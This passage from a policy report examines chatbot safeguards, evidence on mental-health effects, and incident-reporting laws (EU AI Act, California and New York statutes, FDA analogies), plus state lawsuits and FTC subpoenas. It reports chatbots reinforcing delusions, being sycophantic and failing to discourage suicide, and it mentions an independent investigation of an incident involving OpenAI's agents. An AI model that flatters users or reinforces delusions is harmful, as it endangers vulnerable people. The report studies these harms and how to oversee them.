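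Most of these safeguards also require the company to monitor what people write. OpenAI's systems look for signs that a user intends suicide, plans violence or is under 18. Human reviewers can read conversations about harming others and refer an imminent threat to the police. In August 2025 the company said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. Its notes on users scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which is good, but a note could still wrongly describe somebody as a danger to others. Adults mistaken for teenagers must prove their age through an outside company to get the full version back.

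Restrictions may also discourage people from confiding in the chatbot. A teenager who knows that ChatGPT may alert a parent might keep quiet about suicidal thoughts, or take them to a service that alerts nobody. For some teenagers, the alert will bring help they would never have asked for. Without knowing how often each happens, nobody can say whether the alerts do more good than harm.

### Moving somewhere worse

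Some users do leave. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people trying to recreate the model as its retirement approached. An earlier study of 58 users of the companion app Soulmate found that many tried to rebuild their companion on another platform when the app closed.

Users who leave a model because of new restrictions may end up less safe, depending on what they use instead. In Transluce's simulations, one of the newest models reinforced delusions in 2% of conversations and another did so in 36%. Users who recreate GPT-4o through the API don't get ChatGPT's parental controls or break reminders. The people most determined to do this are probably also the most attached to the model, so even a small number of them could offset some of the restrictions' benefit to everyone else.

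No published figure shows how many of Character.AI's two million younger users switched to another chatbot, turned to friends, or did not replace it at all. A large survey of teenagers before and after the change could have measured this.

### Does talking to a chatbot help?

How much users lose from a restriction depends on how much the conversations were helping them. The most encouraging trial, at Dartmouth, tested Therabot, a chatbot that researchers built specifically for therapy. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either to use Therabot for four weeks or to wait. Among those with depression, scores on a 27-point scale fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 without it.

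That is a substantial difference, but a waiting list is a weak comparison because people who know they are not being treated may improve less than they otherwise would. Staff also supervised the conversations. The result suggests that a carefully built chatbot can help people with depression.

Trials of general-purpose chatbots have found less benefit. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) studied 2,302 people in Britain. Some discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, and three quarters of them later said they had followed its advice. Two to three weeks afterwards, their well-being was no better than that of people who had only chatted casually with it. One short conversation is a limited test, because people who say a chatbot changed their life have usually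 talked to it for months.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers randomly assigned only the kind of chatbot and conversation. Participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may simply have talked more.

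Reviews have also been inconclusive. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes an August 2026 review of 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots, by a team that included Torous. The review listed 22 kinds of harm and concluded that nobody knew how often problems such as sycophancy occurred or how much they affected users. Do and colleagues summarise some studies that found less loneliness, depression and suicidal thinking among chatbot users, and others that found more distress.

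Anecdotes also describe benefits. Maples and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app. Thirty said, without being asked, that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. They may be right, in which case closing such an app because of a few deaths could cause more. But they cannot know what they would have done without the app, just as a bereaved family cannot know whether a relative who used one would otherwise have lived.

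All these trials also make the wrong comparison for a developer deciding on a restriction. They compare a chatbot with a waiting list, or one kind of conversation with another, but the developer needs to know how the same users would fare with a more cautious chatbot and with a less cautious one.

### What developers could undo

The steps that changed only software proved easy to reverse. OpenAI replaced a faulty update in about a day and brought back GPT-4o within days of removing it. It could also turn off the switching between models at any time. Lifting restrictions took longer than imposing them. Altman said in October 2025 that a less restricted version for verified adults would arrive around December, but at the end of January OpenAI was still working on it. A company has good reason to move slowly, because one death after it relaxes a safeguard would look much worse than many tedious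 refusals.

Steps that have effects outside the software are harder to reverse. OpenAI cannot take back a referral to the police once officers have gone to someone's home. Character.AI could reopen its chats to teenagers, but that would not undo the distress of those who lost a companion, many of whom have probably found another by now.

Most of the downsides of these restrictions for users remain unmeasured, though some would be fairly easy to measure. OpenAI already uses an automated system to choose, message by message, whether to bring in a more careful model. For a few weeks, the company could make that choice at random for borderline messages where nobody seems to be in immediate danger. It could then ask both groups of users whether the conversation had helped, and check which of them came back in a worse state. Comparing the groups would show both the downsides of using the more careful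 model and the harm it prevents.

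## Who receives the reports and who decides

OpenAI could run that experiment within weeks, but nobody outside the company can, and no authority seems to have ordered one. Much of the other evidence is split between people who cannot see each other's part. The developer has the conversation logs, the number of users and their complaints, while families, clinicians and journalists know who died or became ill. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) adds that regulators have the power to act but no signal to act on. Somebody has to combine all this evidence to judge whether a chatbot contributed to a death. At present the developer usually does so, if it hears of the death.

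The developer also loses money from most restrictions, so people who agree on when a company should act may still disagree about whether to trust it to set that threshold and admit when a case has met it.

### The case for leaving it to developers

A developer can act faster than any regulator. OpenAI restored the old version of GPT-4o in about a day, and an agency would have needed longer just to assemble the complaints. Dai and colleagues point out that a company that collects reports about its own product also knows when it made each update, can quickly gather more data and can fix the fault itself. An outside body has little information beyond the reports.

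Privacy is another reason to keep the logs inside the company. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and their suicidal thoughts, and some would stop if a government agency might read the conversation. Au Yeung and colleagues want much closer monitoring, but even they accept that developers must balance any logging against confidentiality.

Outside authorities also get things wrong. With Opren, the manufacturer asked for a lower dose for elderly patients and the government's advisers refused.

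These reasons support letting a developer act first, but they are much weaker support for letting it decide alone that no action is needed. Speed helps only if the company wants to act, and Guidant said nothing to doctors for about three years after correcting its defibrillator. Dai and colleagues warn that a company running its own reporting scheme could narrow what the scheme covers, ignore the results or avoid publishing them. Privacy is also less of an obstacle after a single death than in routine monitoring, because an investigator needs only one person's conversations and can ask the family for permission.

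Developers have so far disclosed little about the effects of their models after release. They averaged 15% on this in a 2024 transparency index, their lowest score in any area, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor had requested. Bommasani and colleagues argue that outside assessors are more numerous and varied than a company's own staff and have no commercial ties to it. But companies' terms of service often forbid safety research, so someone who tests whether a chatbot reinforces delusions could lose access to it. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for legal protection for such work.

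### How drug regulation divides the job

Drug companies have the same conflict of interest, and governments deal with it by splitting the work between companies and regulators. In the United States, a manufacturer that learns of a serious reaction not listed on the label must tell the FDA within 15 days. Doctors and patients can also report directly to the agency. Its reviewers look for signals across all reports, including those about competitors' products, and the agency can order a new study or a label change.

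That last power is fairly recent. After a trial in 2000 found more heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx, the FDA had to negotiate the wording of a new label with Merck, and the label did not change until April 2002. In 2007 Congress allowed the agency to order such changes and to require studies of drugs already on sale, and two years later it ordered the varenicline trial.

For AI, the most useful part of the American rule is that a company must pass on a report even if it doubts that its drug was to blame. If companies had to report only the deaths they thought their drugs had caused, their opinion would determine what the regulator saw. Under such a rule, Opren's manufacturer could have kept the Belfast report to itself for as long as its medical director suspected other causes. In 2021 America's road safety agency took a similar approach to automated driving, ordering companies to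 report serious crashes if the system had been in use shortly beforehand, whoever was at fault.

Drug regulators have conflicts of interest too. Industry fees fund much of the FDA's work on medicines, and an agency that has approved a product may be slow to admit a mistake. But under this arrangement at least two organisations with different interests see each report.

### Which deaths an AI developer must report

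Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, only the European Union, California and New York had laws that specifically require reports of AI incidents. Of these, only the EU law would normally cover a single death linked to a general-purpose chatbot.

| Law | Must a developer report a single chatbot-linked death? | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, for the most advanced models, if the model led to the death directly or indirectly | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay", or 10 days under a voluntary code |
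| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Only if the chatbot is part of a "high-risk" system | The AI Office or a national authority | 10 days |
| California SB 53 | Not normally | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days for the incidents it covers |
| California SB 243 | No, only yearly totals of referrals to crisis services | Office of Suicide Prevention | Yearly, from July 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Not normally | State officials | 72 hours for the incidents it covers |

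Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2025 to developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, they must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The Act doesn't specify a number of days.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, sets deadlines for these reports. A company that has signed the code must report a death within 10 days of learning that its model was involved, and serious harm to someone's physical or mental health within 15. The first report describes what happened, which model was involved and what the company has done about it. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report analysing the root cause within 60 days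 of resolving the incident. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, so it has the legal duty to report but is not bound by these deadlines.

A company must report within the code's deadlines if it has established that its model led to a death, even indirectly, or if it suspects this "with reasonable likelihood". A transcript could be enough to meet this standard, without population rates. A developer that learned of a case like the University of California patient's first breakdown would probably have 15 days to report it. It could more easily leave out her relapse, in which ChatGPT played a smaller part.

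But the company decides what is reasonably likely. If the family is suing, a report that the company suspects its own chatbot could contradict what its lawyers are telling the court. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal cautions that it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice. Companies also have little official guidance on borderline cases. The European Commission (2025) drafted guidance on serious incidents, but it covers only high-risk systems and excludes incidents involving general-purpose models.

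The code makes it harder for a company to claim it never heard about a death. Signatories must check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and tell users and other outsiders how to report.

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* sets a lower standard for reporting deaths. The company must report as soon as it suspects a causal link, and at most 10 days after learning of the incident. However, the article applies only to high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) lists employment, education and migration among the fields these cover, so an ordinary chatbot that someone confides in is usually not included.

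It is also unclear whether Article 73 has any practical effect yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal*, written before the final vote, counted incident reporting among the duties to be delayed. The final text does not list Article 73 among the delayed provisions, but it postpones the rules that define a high-risk system, so the article probably applies to little until those rules take effect.

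Under Article 73, a company investigating an incident must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule would be worth extending to every chatbot, because AI developers like to fix a fault within hours, and the fix can destroy the evidence. A company can preserve the evidence by keeping a copy of the old version.

The July 2026 law also gave the AI Office stronger powers over chatbots that a company builds on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. On their own initiative or after a complaint, AI Office officials can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records, demand access to the system and order the company to keep its data. A complaint from a bereaved family could therefore prompt an inspection, but the AI Office would be looking for a breach of the Act, and a chatbot can contribute to a death without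 its developer breaking any of the Act's rules. For general-purpose models themselves, the European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can request access to it, including its source code.

American laws require much less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers only a few of the largest developers. It mainly concerns catastrophes, defined as single incidents of certain kinds that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. One death can count if it results from stolen or altered model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or from a loss of control over the model. A suicide after months of conversation would not normally count, nor would 51 separate ones. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, is similarly narrow. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither law requires the state to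 make the reports public.

SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts and, from July 2027, to tell the state each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number is a poor measure of harm. It could rise because more users are in danger or because the chatbot has become better at detecting them, and companies do not have to report how many users they have, which is needed to calculate a rate. The law also lets people sue over an injury caused by a violation. New York's law on AI companions requires a procedure for suicidal users too, but it does not require companies to report when one of them dies.

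### Proposals for a wider system

Bommasani and colleagues recommended a government-run system that requires developers to report harmful incidents and allows users to report them too. They would start with a short, tightly defined list of harms, because broad criteria in other fields have sometimes made important reports hard to find among trivial ones. The agency running the system would widen the list as it learned more. It would also pass reports to whichever agency knew the subject best, which for psychosis would presumably be a health department.

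SB 53 became law about three months after their report. It does start narrow, but with disasters that have hardly ever happened, and it leaves out the deaths that families were already reporting.

The system would be weaker if, as they suggest, a developer could avoid the mandatory reports by testing its product sufficiently before release and publishing a summary. The main reason to collect reports after release is to find the harms that testing misses.

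Dai and colleagues propose that whoever runs a reporting scheme should analyse the reports together over time and act when a pattern appears. They contrast two American databases. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must reply. Academics have found worrying patterns in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that came from analysing them as a group. The national vaccine database was set up to detect such patterns, and its reports have repeatedly revealed side effects that were new to doctors. A chatbot developer that answers grieving families one at a time could likewise miss what their cases have in common.

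A charity or university could run the scheme instead of the developer, but would have trouble paying for it. Many outside audits of technology companies depend on grants and shut down when the money runs out. The charity or university would also have to persuade the developer to act. Mozilla, a non-profit, collected reports of regrettable videos that YouTube had recommended, and YouTube never said whether it had changed anything as a result.

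Au Yeung and colleagues suggest adapting Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which doctors already trust and a government agency backs. Its website accepts reports about software and AI, but the agency regulates medical products and ChatGPT isn't sold as one. Someone would have to decide that the scheme should cover general-purpose chatbots.

They also want clinicians to take a "technological history" from patients with new psychosis or mania. Clinicians would ask patients which chatbots they use, for how long, whether they use them at night, and whether they would share the transcripts. Searches of hospital records like those in Denmark and Tennessee would then miss fewer cases.

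### Missing, duplicate and false reports

Any of these systems would miss most cases. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that compliance is low even where the law requires people to report reactions to vaccines. Reporting of harm from chatbots would probably be even less complete, since relatives may never see the conversations and the developer may not learn of a death. Confidentiality may encourage reports from people who fear the consequences. NASA runs a confidential reporting scheme for the aviation regulator, and employees of AI companies might use something similar to report faults that their managers would rather keep quiet.

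Duplicate reports should be easier to handle than they are for drugs, because every report of the same death would concern the same ChatGPT account. An agency could match most of them by asking for the account name and the dates of the conversations.

False reports are a bigger worry because anyone can forge a screenshot. Dai and colleagues compare the danger to "review bombing", in which crowds flood a website with hostile ratings. Users angry about losing GPT-4o could have flooded its replacement with false reports in the same way. A developer can check a transcript against its own records, but then a company accused of harm would be deciding whether the evidence against it is genuine. Au Yeung and colleagues raise the possibility that chatbots could cryptographically sign their replies, which in principle would let an outside investigator confirm that a transcript is authentic.

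An agency could probably cope with the number of reports. Even if people reported all of the roughly 108,000 suicides expected among ChatGPT's users each year, that would add less than 2% to the 6 million reports the FDA already processes. Investigating them would be harder, since reading months of conversation takes far longer than reading a form about a drug's side effect. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the US system for reporting cyberattacks will cost billions of dollars to run over ten years.

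### Lawsuits and subpoenas

American officials have acted without waiting for a reporting system. In December 2025 the National Association of Attorneys General wrote to leading AI companies that "sycophantic and delusional" AI was a danger to the public, including children, and insisted on stronger safeguards. On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

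The states may be able to win without showing that ChatGPT raised the rate of any harm. A claim that a company deceived its customers generally depends on what the company told them, whether it was misleading and whether it mattered to them. A few transcripts and some internal emails could settle those questions, and a study of suicide rates might not be relevant.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces national consumer protection law, can act on similar grounds. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later that month, and that Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how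 it designs its models. By early December, neither the inquiry nor the states' suits had established that either company broke the law.

The FTC can also act against practices that are unfair without being deceptive. It must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. This test is close to the threshold argument, except that the commission and the courts, rather than the company, judge the harms and benefits.

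Lawsuits and subpoenas can force a company to hand over records it would never have published, but they are slow and usually begin after people have been hurt. They may also discourage disclosure. If the states win because OpenAI described ChatGPT as safe, other developers may say less about safety and publish fewer figures like OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis. A legal duty to report would reduce that risk, because a company could not avoid the duty by keeping quiet.

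An outside review of one event can be much quicker. In August 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, about a July incident involving OpenAI's agents. It examined what the agents had done and why, without needing to know how often such incidents happen. Clinicians and engineers from outside the company could review a chatbot-linked death in the same way, with the family's consent and the developer's records. Somebody would still need the authority to obtain those records if the developer refused, and to order a change if the review found one necessary.
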